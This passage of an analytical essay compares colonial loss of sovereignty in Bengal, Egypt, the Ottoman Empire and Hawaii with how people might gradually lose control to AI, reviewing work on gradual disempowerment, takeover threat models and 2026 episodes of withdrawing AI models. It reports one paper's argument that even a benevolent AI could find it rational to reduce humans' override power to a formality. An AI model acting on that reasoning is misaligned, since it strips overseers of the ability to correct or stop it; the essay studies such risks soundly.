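The debt council survived, without its German, Austrian and Hungarian members, to calculate the shares and receive payments. If a successor state did not offer enough security, the League of Nations could appoint an international body to collect the taxes that state had pledged. The treaty exempted Turkey. According to Hansard, a British minister told the House of Commons in December 1925 that, as far as he knew, only Palestine, then under British rule, had paid the council anything. Turkey had paid nothing for more than two years, and no foreign commission had taken over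 its taxes.

Control over trade returned more slowly. Britain and France wanted to restrict Turkish tariffs for twenty years, but *İktisadi Bağımsızlık Çerçevesinde 1929 Gümrük Tarifesinin Ekonomi Politiği* (Duman and Aydın, 2023) reports that Turkey got the period reduced to five. Until 1929 Turkey had to apply the 1916 rates to goods from the countries that had signed, so by the tax test it was not fully sovereign for its first six years.

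Turkey set new tariffs as soon as the restriction ended. Barlas (2016), in *Post-war Economies (Turkey)*, puts the average protection under these tariffs at 46 per cent and notes that the government nationalised foreign-owned railways between 1929 and 1937. In 1933, during the Depression, Turkey's creditors agreed to cut its debt from 107.5 million gold lira to 8.6 million. Turkey made the last payment in 1954, a hundred years after the first Ottoman foreign loan.

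The state that recovered control was much smaller than the empire that had lost it, and its people had suffered terribly. Barlas gives figures for the territory of modern Turkey. The Muslim population fell by two million during the First World War. The Armenian population fell from 1.5 million to 100,000 during the wars, mainly because of the genocide that the Ottoman government began in 1915. About the time of a population exchange with Greece, 1.2 million Greek Orthodox people left. Many of the merchants and bankers who had connected the empire to European trade belonged to these two Christian communities.

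### Egypt's recovery in stages

Britain made Egypt a protectorate in 1914 and used its labour, animals and grain in the First World War. In March 1919 the British deported Saad Zaghlul, a nationalist leader who had asked to put Egypt's case in London. Protests spread across the country. Railway workers, lawyers and civil servants went on strike, and villagers cut railway lines. British troops suppressed the revolt, but the government in London accepted that it needed a new arrangement with Egypt.

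Negotiations failed in 1921, and the British exiled Zaghlul again. British cabinet papers in the Qatar Digital Library record that he was on his way to the Seychelles with five colleagues while Lord Allenby, the high commissioner, continued talks with other Egyptians. Because no Egyptian government could sign a treaty on British terms, Britain ended the protectorate by its own declaration on 28 February 1922. Hansard records that a minister told the House of Lords that day. Historians give Allenby much of the credit, and *The Reoccupation of Northern Africa* attributes the change to firm protests from him and other British officials in Egypt.

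According to the text in the Qatar Digital Library's *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt*, the declaration recognised Egypt as "an independent sovereign State" but "absolutely reserved" four matters to Britain: the security of imperial communications, the defence of Egypt, the protection of foreigners and minorities, and Sudan. Egypt had regained formal sovereignty, but British troops stayed.

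The rest returned one piece at a time:

| Year | What Egypt regained | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | A treaty limited British troops in peacetime to the Suez Canal zone | Britain could use Egyptian ports and airfields in wartime |
| 1937 | The capitulatory powers gave up their privileges | The mixed courts kept foreigners' cases for twelve more years |
| 1940 | Britain and Egypt abolished the Caisse | British troops were fighting a war from Egyptian soil |
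| 1949 | The mixed courts closed | British troops in the canal zone |
| 1956 | The last British troops left in June, and Egypt nationalised the canal company in July | Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn, then withdrew under American and other pressure |

The UK Parliament's *Convention relative to the Abolition of the 'Caisse de la Dette Publique Egyptienne'* (1940) dates the end of the Caisse, Egypt's debt commission, to 17 July 1940, after 64 years. Britain needed Egypt's cooperation in the war and had little reason to defend the commission.

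Formal independence did not guarantee that a state controlled its own government. Egypt had been independent for twenty years when, on 4 February 1942, British tanks surrounded the Abdin Palace in Cairo and King Farouk gave in to the British ambassador's demand that he appoint a prime minister of Britain's choice.

### Indian independence

The nawabs of Bengal never regained control of their government. An all-India movement ended British rule, and its main organisation, the Indian National Congress, was not founded until 1885.

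India regained some economic control while it was still a colony. During the First World War it contributed more than a million men and a large sum of money, and Britain let it raise its duty on imported cotton cloth despite protests from Lancashire mills. From 1921 London agreed not to interfere with tariffs that the government of India and its legislature both supported. British officials still ran that government, but by 1931 it was charging a 25 per cent duty on British cotton goods.

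Congress also learned to withdraw cooperation on a large scale. Under Mohandas Gandhi's leadership, millions boycotted British cloth, courts and schools in the early 1920s, then defied the government's salt monopoly in 1930. Britain could imprison the leaders, as it did again in 1942, but it relied on Indians for most of its soldiers, police and clerks.

The Second World War made British rule harder to maintain. About 2.5 million Indians served in the armed forces. Before the war, India had been in debt to Britain, but Britain bought so much from India on credit during the war that by the end it owed India about £1.3 billion. In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British commanders could no longer be sure that Indian troops would put down a general revolt. India became independent in August 1947, and partition divided Bengal between India and Pakistan. Violence across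 the subcontinent killed hundreds of thousands of people, and more than ten million fled their homes.

Historians still argue about whether the war or the nationalist movement mattered more. The war explains the timing better than the movement does, but a bankrupt Britain might have stayed longer or handed power to princes if no mass movement had been ready to make government impossible.

### What made recovery possible

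War among the controlling powers gave the Ottoman Empire an opening to abolish the capitulations in 1914, and weakened Britain's hold on India after 1945. But the Ottoman defeat in 1918 brought the capitulations back, and the Spanish-American War hastened Hawaii's annexation. War helped only where local people had an organisation that could use the opportunity.

States seem to have regained control faster where more of their institutions had survived. The Turkish nationalists inherited army officers, provincial officials and tax collectors from the empire, and almost all the OPDA's staff had been local people. Egypt still had a cabinet and ministries, though British advisers directed them. In Bengal the Company had dissolved the nawab's army and taken over his revenue offices, so Indian nationalists had to build new organisations and work through legislatures that the British had created.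 India was also far larger and more valuable to Britain, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Occupying powers needed local labour, which gave ordinary people a way to exert pressure. Egyptian railway workers could stop the trains that British troops used, and Indian soldiers and clerks could refuse orders. Native Hawaiians had much less of this power because most plantation workers came from abroad. The sugar industry could have continued even if every Native Hawaiian had gone on strike.

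The United States acquired the Philippines from Spain in 1898, but unlike Hawaii, the islands later became independent. They had a far larger population than Hawaii, few American settlers and an elected legislature controlled by Filipinos who wanted independence. The United States also gained a reason to give up the islands, because American sugar and dairy producers wanted to keep out Philippine goods and labour unions wanted to keep out Filipino workers. Congress promised independence in 1934, and it followed in 1946.

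Hawaii's sugar companies wanted to stay inside the American tariff, and after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 the navy regarded the islands as essential. In June 1959 voters could choose between statehood and remaining a territory, but not independence, and more than nine-tenths chose statehood. By then Native Hawaiians, including people of part-Hawaiian descent, were less than a fifth of the population, so they could not have won a vote for independence by themselves. A movement for Native Hawaiian self-government has grown since the 1970s, and its supporters disagree about whether to seek recognition within the United States or full independence.

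## The argument from these cases to AI, premise by premise

An argument from Bengal, Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Hawaii to artificial intelligence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders gained control over taxes, budgets or law while commerce was growing.
2. Harm did not move the people who could have acted until reversing the loss had become costly.
3. General mechanisms explain this. Governments delegated administration, came to depend on outsiders, faced local intermediaries who profited from them, and bargained from a weaker position as time went on.
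4. The same mechanisms can operate between people and AI systems.
5. So AI systems could gain lasting control of a society before it suffered visible harm.

The historical premises are true only with reservations. Commerce was growing for most of the period in each case, though Hawaii's monarchy fell during a slump. Many people suffered early, and a few rulers, such as Siraj-ud-Daula in Bengal, objected in time and lost anyway. Delegation and dependence explain the loss of particular taxes better than the loss of whole governments, which also required soldiers. The cases still support the more modest claim that a government can sign away important powers during good years. Whether this is relevant to AI depends mostly on the fourth premise.

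### Kokotajlo's use of history

In 2020, Kokotajlo wrote about European expansion as part of an argument with other forecasters, many of whom treated faster growth in world output as the sign that AI was transforming the world. He argued that growth is a late effect of new AI abilities, because companies must first design products, build factories and win customers. Gaining political influence might take less time and far fewer machines. He imagines one very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, too expensive to replace ordinary workers but affordable as the power behind a political faction. It might only need to persuade powerful people to ignore those asking for more safeguards.

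He draws his precedent from a graph of estimated world output over ten thousand years. In 1700 output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth became much faster only around 1850. Yet he writes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks the rest of the world had passed its point of no return by then.

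That date is too early for Bengal. In 1700 the English East India Company was almost defenceless on land there, and a nawab still had some chance of defeating it at Buxar in 1764. But a later date also fits the order of events that Kokotajlo describes, because Buxar came long before 1850. The other three cases do not fit that order, because Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Hawaii lost control after world growth had accelerated.

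The historical cases illustrate a different problem with relying on growth figures from the one Kokotajlo describes. In his account, there is no warning in the growth figures because growth has not yet sped up, so a forecaster who waits for it before worrying may wait too long. In Egypt in 1864, exports were growing very fast, and both the government and its lenders took this as a sign that the country could afford more debt. The mistake there is that a minister who sees growth may stop worrying too soon. Evidence that one of these mistakes is common does not show that the other is.

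Kokotajlo called the analogy far from perfect and was unsure what in colonial history would correspond to an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. He also accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerated. The history shows only that the order of events he proposed has a precedent.

### Gradual disempowerment

Many of Kokotajlo's scenarios involve an AI that sets out to gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI does this. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests, however badly, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and function worse if they neglect them. If AI can do the same work better or more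 cheaply, the need for people declines, and votes and purchases lose much of their force too. Native Hawaiians had little leverage as workers over the sugar industry, because most of its labor came from abroad.

A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies instead, that reason would weaken, as it has in some states that depend on oil. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a government dares to do, but automated forces might remove that limit. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might find those laws too complex to challenge. Elections could continue throughout these changes, and ministers could still formally make the decisions.

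Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that does not, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind its neighbours. Workers and employers will also invest less in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacement more likely. Some remedies could merely shift the problem. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it at the same time as it stops needing them.

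People can keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and strong growth can hide it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run industries outbid them for land, energy and materials. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise for years, then collapse before automation is complete.

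Gradual disempowerment is a separate danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The usual argument for worrying about misaligned AI is that money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal may try to acquire them. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, so testing individual systems for hidden goals would not be enough to prevent it.

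*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a third possibility, in which a single AI has a correct goal and no competitors. The paper argues that even an AI designed to promote human welfare could find it rational to leave people with authority in name only, because their power to override it is an obstacle whatever its goal.

AI systems can also become more powerful without anyone losing power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains the power to do things, and so do the patients. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, then asks what else would have to be true for people to lose theirs. In the simplest case, AI systems use force. But people would probably fight back, so an AI might do better by trading with them. We would then need a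 further argument to show that trade causes people to lose power.

The historical cases supply part of that argument. Hawaii's reciprocity treaty was a trade deal that both sides wanted, yet it weakened the kingdom's bargaining position. But Bales concludes that the most radical outcome, in which people no longer influence the direction of civilisation, would require extremely powerful AI. He considers the case for expecting this speculative.

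### Prosperous people without influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines what would have to go wrong for AI to cause a permanent catastrophe. It treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In this outcome, people might remain numerous and materially prosperous but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it.

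In this account of the gradual route, people and institutions hand over important decisions because AI seems more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives. The loss of control becomes permanent only if no realistic way to restore those institutions remains. People who delegate all the work therefore still have control if they can replace the system or change its aims.

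Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch an AI off but have no other way to provide an essential service, such as medical care or communications. This weakens the common reply that people could always switch the AI off, and it resembles the difference between formal and effective sovereignty. Similarly, Hawaii had the legal right to end its reciprocity treaty in 1886, but ending it would have ruined many planters. Backup systems, trained staff and regular practice in working without AI would make switching it off more realistic.

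### Evidence of the four mechanisms in 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence of administration being delegated to AI comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and 90 per cent by November, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

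Writing code is different from deciding what code to write. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a figure that comes closer to measuring control, since leading research involves more than carrying out instructions. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work, but most could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. The figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend, but they suggest that people let AI carry out tasks much sooner than they let it direct them.

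In Bengal, delegating tax collection transferred control only when the person who had delegated it could no longer take it back. The East India Company left the work to its Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, and dismissed him when it wanted to. The nawab had delegated the same work to the Company but could not dismiss it.

Delegation to AI has also been uneven. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study from early 2026 of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Anthropic's programming agent typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time without human intervention. The longest 0.1 per cent of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. These figures don't cover taxes, budgets or courts, the powers that the four states lost.

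**Dependence.** An institution depends on AI to the extent that it would be worse off if it stopped using it, which a count of delegated tasks does not measure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. By August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and they built tools to monitor the agents instead.

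The company was also hiring for a smaller share of junior technical posts. If fewer people learn the work, fewer will be able to take it back later. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats this as one step in a longer process in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, delegate more, and lose the skills they would need to object. So far this process is a theory. Anthropic is an extreme case, and its managers now emphasize judgment more when they hire, which could help preserve control.

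A company could directly test how hard it would be to withdraw its AI agents by switching them off in one department for a month and recording which work stopped. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. These figures would help outsiders see whether oversight was keeping up, but not how hard it would be to withdraw the agents.

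**Local intermediaries.** Many people already profit from AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's sales staff closed more deals per person as agents spread through the company. It is harder to show that people who profit from AI use politics to protect their gains. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits, but this is weaker evidence than a record of laws they have blocked.

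There is also evidence on the other side. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable international way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, although it profits from that development. It argued that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead. The merchants in the earlier invented example were in much the same position, since each would lose by refusing a deal that the others accepted.

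**A worsening bargaining position.** This mechanism has the weakest evidence. It showed in Hawaii when the United States demanded and got Pearl Harbor as part of renewing the treaty. None of the studies above documents an AI system, or a company that owns one, extracting a similar concession from users who could no longer leave.

One possible indicator for workers as a whole is labour's share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues report that for over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to paying for labour. A lasting fall would suggest that employers needed people less. But the fall might come too late to be a useful warning, and it could have causes other than AI.

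Dependence on AI also gives power first to the companies that own the systems. For AI itself to gain control, the systems would have to escape their owners' control, or the owners would have to become unable to manage without them. Anthropic's figures are relevant because the company owns its AI and also uses it heavily.

### Jedlička's objection

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down. When a technology threatens people's work or freedom, they organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens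 are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups were.

Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would drift in the same direction. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies use it. Within countries, he imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and people who have lost jobs or independence because of it. Fear of very advanced AI could even provoke a political upheaval that changed its development before anyone had built it. He calls this a social singularity.

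The best reply is that a gradual loss of control does not require a passive population, because people can resist and still lose. Mir Qasim built an army, Egypt's chamber claimed the right to vote on the budget, and more than 21,000 Hawaiians signed a petition against annexation. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, resistance might be much harder, especially if the state had automated its police.

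His AI-loyalists could also make resistance harder. They resemble the planters and bankers who defended foreign connections because they profited from them. But both the loyalists and the opposing movement are projections.

The objection is stronger when applied to early resistance. Japan's leaders heard warnings about Egypt in 1879 and, after some hesitation, avoided a large foreign loan while they still had other sources of money. People who now strike, regulate or argue over AI may be acting at a similarly early stage. Their efforts make gradual disempowerment less likely, but not impossible.

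Resistance also depends on people noticing a loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise an economic or political loss, but may never recognise a cultural one. Culture shapes the values by which people judge change, so if AI altered those values, people would feel only that they wanted different things. This is possible but hard to test, because people's contentment would count as evidence that AI had changed their values. British officials in Egypt reasoned in a similarly closed way when they took prosperity as proof of consent.

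*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about individual users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received better ratings than average.

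Such conversations also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of people giving ratings may have changed. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". People can therefore approve of a response at first without noticing a loss of control, but at least some notice afterwards. Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as a loss of control. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars has not lost control in this sense if satellite navigation takes him where he wants to go.

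### Possible and likely

The argument's conclusion is that AI *could* gain lasting control before any harm is visible. A consistent account of how this might happen is enough to support that conclusion. Showing that this is likely requires evidence about how often each step would follow from the one before, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest.

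They also explain why an estimate of the total risk should include the gradual route. Let *E* be a permanent catastrophe, which may be extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Let *C* be a sudden or gradual disaster on the scale of a whole civilisation that AI helped cause. Then:

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

The last term would include people who stayed prosperous but permanently lost their influence. An estimate based only on disasters sets that term to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figure for it.

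An invented example shows how much the separate steps matter. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a society delegates most important decisions to AI. If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that withdrawal becomes extremely costly. If that happens, there is a 40 per cent chance that resistance fails, and then a 50 per cent chance that the loss is permanent. The chance of the whole sequence is:

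0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 per cent

The result would rise to only 10 per cent if delegation were certain, and to 20 per cent if resistance were certain to fail. The figures on AI-written code are mainly evidence about delegation, so most of the uncertainty would remain even if AI wrote all the code at every software company.

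## Where AI differs from a colonial power

The East India Company had a royal charter, its own soldiers and the support of the British navy. An AI system has none of these, and people can switch it off. These differences make a quiet loss of control to AI less likely than the historical cases suggest, though other differences make it more likely.

| | Colonial powers | AI systems in 2026 | Quiet loss of control to AI |
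|---|---|---|---|
| Force and money | Had a home state, army and treasury | Have none of their own | Less likely |
| Origin | Answered to people abroad | People build, train, test and own them | Less likely |
| Removal | Usually took a war or mass revolt | Owners and governments can withdraw them | Less likely while this lasts |
| Numbers and speed | Had few officials and slow letters | Run as many fast copies | More likely |
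| Labour | Needed local workers, taxpayers and soldiers | May replace them | More likely |
| Aims | Often quarrelled among themselves | Unknown | Unclear |
| Property and debt | Had governments to enforce their claims | Generally have no legal rights | Unclear |

### No state, army or treasury

Foreign soldiers were present in all four cases in which outsiders took over a whole government. An outsider without soldiers might at most control some taxes, as the Ottoman Empire's creditors did, and even those creditors had the support of European governments.

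Unlike the East India Company, AI systems do not command an army. But most of the Company's soldiers in Bengal were Indian, so it did not have to bring a large army with it. An AI system would not need its own army either if governments let it run theirs. Air Force Times (2026) reported that the American military was already using AI tools to help target weapons and plan operations. These tools do not command troops, but the difference would shrink if governments let AI operate weapons without human approval.

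### People build, test and own AI

The nawabs of Bengal had no say in how the Company chose or trained its officials, whereas people decide how to train an AI model and can test it before release and retrain it afterwards. In June 2026 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, two governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

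By the third day after the model's release, the American government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed some of its safeguards. The safeguards were meant to stop people misusing the model, so the bypass is little evidence about the model's own goals, but it shows that extensive testing can miss faults.

Ownership can also give less control than it seems to. The East India Company's directors in London often learned of their employees' actions in India too late to change them. AI developers get reports immediately, but they can face the same problem if AI agents produce more than staff have time to read.

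### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using them, including its foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

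The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the bypass in over 99 per cent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day.

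The episode shows that a government can have a widely used model switched off within hours. After the Battle of Buxar in 1764, no nawab had such power over the Company. But this was an easy test, because the models were three days old and customers could still use Anthropic's older ones. Res Publica asks what would have happened if European companies had first spent months building critical systems on Fable. The models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, had also stayed on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had published them, no order could have recalled every copy. And because the dispute was about people misusing the models, it did not test whether a government could withdraw an AI that was trying to stay in use.

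The models were restored on 1 July, after the government got new safeguards and promises and lifted its controls, so their return does not show that the government could not manage without them. Commercial pressure may have helped, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, as Rozenshtein noted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to avoid a long quarrel. Both sides wanted a quick settlement, so nobody learned whether the government could have kept the models off for a year.

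The US Department of Defense's move to stop using Claude is better evidence about withdrawing AI that people already depend on. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave its own staff and contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Air Force Times found some staff doing tasks they had used Claude for by hand in Excel, while others delayed in the hope of a settlement. One contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that changing the model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

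The department succeeded anyway. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September officials expected to finish moving classified work by October. In early October, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported, citing the BBC, that the department had stopped using Claude after missing a deadline at the end of August. It had turned to other companies' models, including OpenAI's and Google's. So it had ended its dependence on one supplier but not on AI, much as a debtor might pay off one bank by borrowing from another.

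### Copying and speed

A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow, whereas a colonial government had to train each experienced official and ship him out. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, adds that AI can work constantly and make decisions faster than any person, so it could be a better chief executive or politician without being cleverer than people in every way. A society could therefore come to depend on AI much faster than Bengal came to depend on the Company, which makes a quiet loss of control more likely.

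Copies of an AI still need data centres, which people own and can disconnect. Speed can also help those trying to keep control. The June order took effect within hours, but it required only one letter to one company. A legislature that must study a problem, agree on a law and set up a regulator may take years, and AI does little to speed up the politics.

### The labour that empires needed

Around 1900, about a thousand senior officials, most of them British, governed some 230 million people in British India. Indians did nearly all the other work of government, paid its taxes, and supplied most of its soldiers.

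Bengal's weavers and Egypt's villagers were mistreated even though they were needed. But people whose work was essential could eventually join together and refuse to do it. Egyptian railway workers did so in 1919 and Indian sailors in 1946, and both refusals helped persuade Britain to give up control.

Colonised people had less to bargain with where the colonisers wanted land and had other workers. In Tasmania, British settlers wanted pasture for sheep and used convict labour. Violence and disease reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand in 1803 to a few hundred by the mid-1830s. Native Hawaiians were in a similar but less extreme position after planters brought in workers from Asia.

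AI could put far more people in that position. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots endangered them and strikes stopped production. If AI and robots did the work, strikes would no longer stop production, and AI surveillance would make protest harder. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

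Governments would also lose revenue, since they get more from taxes on labour than from any other source. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models that each country would collect from sales to its own residents. The tax could fund public services, including in countries without AI companies of their own. But a government funded by a token tax would need people to buy AI services rather than to work, so citizens would regain little of the power that comes from being able to strike. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax while they still have reasons to look after citizens.

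The effect of AI replacing labour depends on how much work it can do. People would still have votes and property, and they may keep some jobs for a long time. In the historical cases, workers' bargaining power also did little to prevent the first loss of control. The East India Company, for example, took Bengal with the help of Indian soldiers.

### Shared aims, property and debt

Colonial powers often blocked one another, which helped protect Siam and the Ottoman Empire. Whether people could play AI systems off against each other depends on what those systems want, if they want anything.

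Bales lists three things that would affect whether AI systems cooperated to seize power: whether they could reason well enough to do so, whether people had anything to offer them, and whether they could make deals with each other more easily than with people. He adds that if some systems cared about people, they might set up safeguards against the rest. Copies of one model may behave more alike than the Company's officials did, but copies working for rival firms could have opposing instructions.

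AI systems could gradually disempower people without sharing any aims, since each could displace people while serving its own owner. In the American "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of shares within minutes. No one had wanted this, and prices mostly recovered the same day.

Laws on property and debt could either help AI gain power over people or limit that power. An AI system generally cannot own a bond or sue a debtor, so it could not do in its own name what Egypt's bondholders did, but a company run by AI could. The company would need human courts to collect its debts, which would give people some power over it. Bondholders had a similar weakness when the Ottoman government suspended payments in 1914.

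Courts routinely enforce ordinary contracts, so a government might end up collecting debts from its own citizens for companies that no person really directed. If AI systems could legally own property, they would have something to lose by breaking the law, but they would also have money to pay people to take their side.

### AI companies and powerful states

The historical cases fit AI companies and powerful states better than they fit AI systems, because companies and states already have money, legal rights and political influence. The political scientist Allison Stanger compared technology companies with the East India Company in a 2025 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes her warning that "democratic societies risk permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns".

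Stanger's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in 2025. In the excerpt that The Jackpot reprinted as *The AI Raj*, she describes how it gained access to federal payment systems and then, according to reports, the ability to alter government databases. She argues that the East India Company similarly used its commercial success to justify taking on more public powers. She thinks technology has compressed centuries of such change into months.

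Stanger is right that a private body can acquire public functions in the name of efficiency. She also writes that few people at the time noticed sovereignty passing to the Company, but two nawabs had gone to war to prevent it. Musk's position depended on the American president, and he left the government within months. In that respect he was more like Muhammad Reza Khan, the deputy whom the Company could dismiss, than like the Company.

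The historian William Dalrymple draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history, that "states can master corporations", according to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*. At its peak the East India Company had more than 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, and about 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned its shares. The British government still took over its Indian possessions in 1858, after a major rebellion.

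But the takeover gave India to the Crown, not to Indians. The withdrawal of June 2026 was similar in that the American government overruled an American company, and users in other countries lost access without their governments having any say. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes European politicians who feared that a foreign government could unplug their countries overnight. The European Union gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. The French AI and Digital Council concluded in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that an American "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical.

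Europe's dependence on AI companies is economic entanglement, since European governments still set their own taxes and laws. But it could let those companies use hold-up, demanding better terms once the other side depends on them, as the United States did with Hawaii. Carvalho describes a firm that dismisses workers and reorganises around AI, after which its supplier raises prices and takes most of the gain. The European Commission has proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but under its plan only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

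### Carvalho's closer precedent

Carvalho, too, is mainly concerned with people using AI to gain power over other people. He suggests the closest precedent may be colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and removed children from their families. They also suppressed religious rituals, hunting and fishing, and traditional political institutions. Many communities could no longer keep up their old way of life and had lost much of what would have helped them succeed in the new one.

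Carvalho fears that AI could cause a similar collapse in human skills. Suppose a program improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 per cent. Fewer students then learn programming, so the next generation is weaker, and the same program beats 95 per cent of them without improving. Employers then automate more of the work, which discourages still more students. He also argues that people who never do the basic work in a field may not develop the judgment to supervise it. If so, a society could keep the legal power to withdraw AI but have nobody able to take over its work.

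Disease, killing and deliberate policy caused much of the damage to indigenous societies, whereas most people choose to use AI. People's skills also do not always decline when machines outperform them. Carvalho himself notes that professional players of the board game Go studied the program that beat their champion in 2016 and changed how they played. In 2023 a human player beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses. Native Hawaiians also organised a mass petition in 1897 despite their cultural losses. The precedent is therefore more useful for explaining why a loss of control might last than how it would begin.

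### Which differences break the argument

A difference between AI and a colonial power defeats the argument from history only if it would prevent a lasting loss of control no matter how much people relied on AI. The ability to withdraw AI with tolerable disruption would meet this test, because people who can still remove a system have not lost control to it. Human command of the army and police probably would too, since outsiders rarely took over a whole government without soldiers. But governments could give up either protection, for example by automating their forces or letting the skills needed to replace AI disappear.

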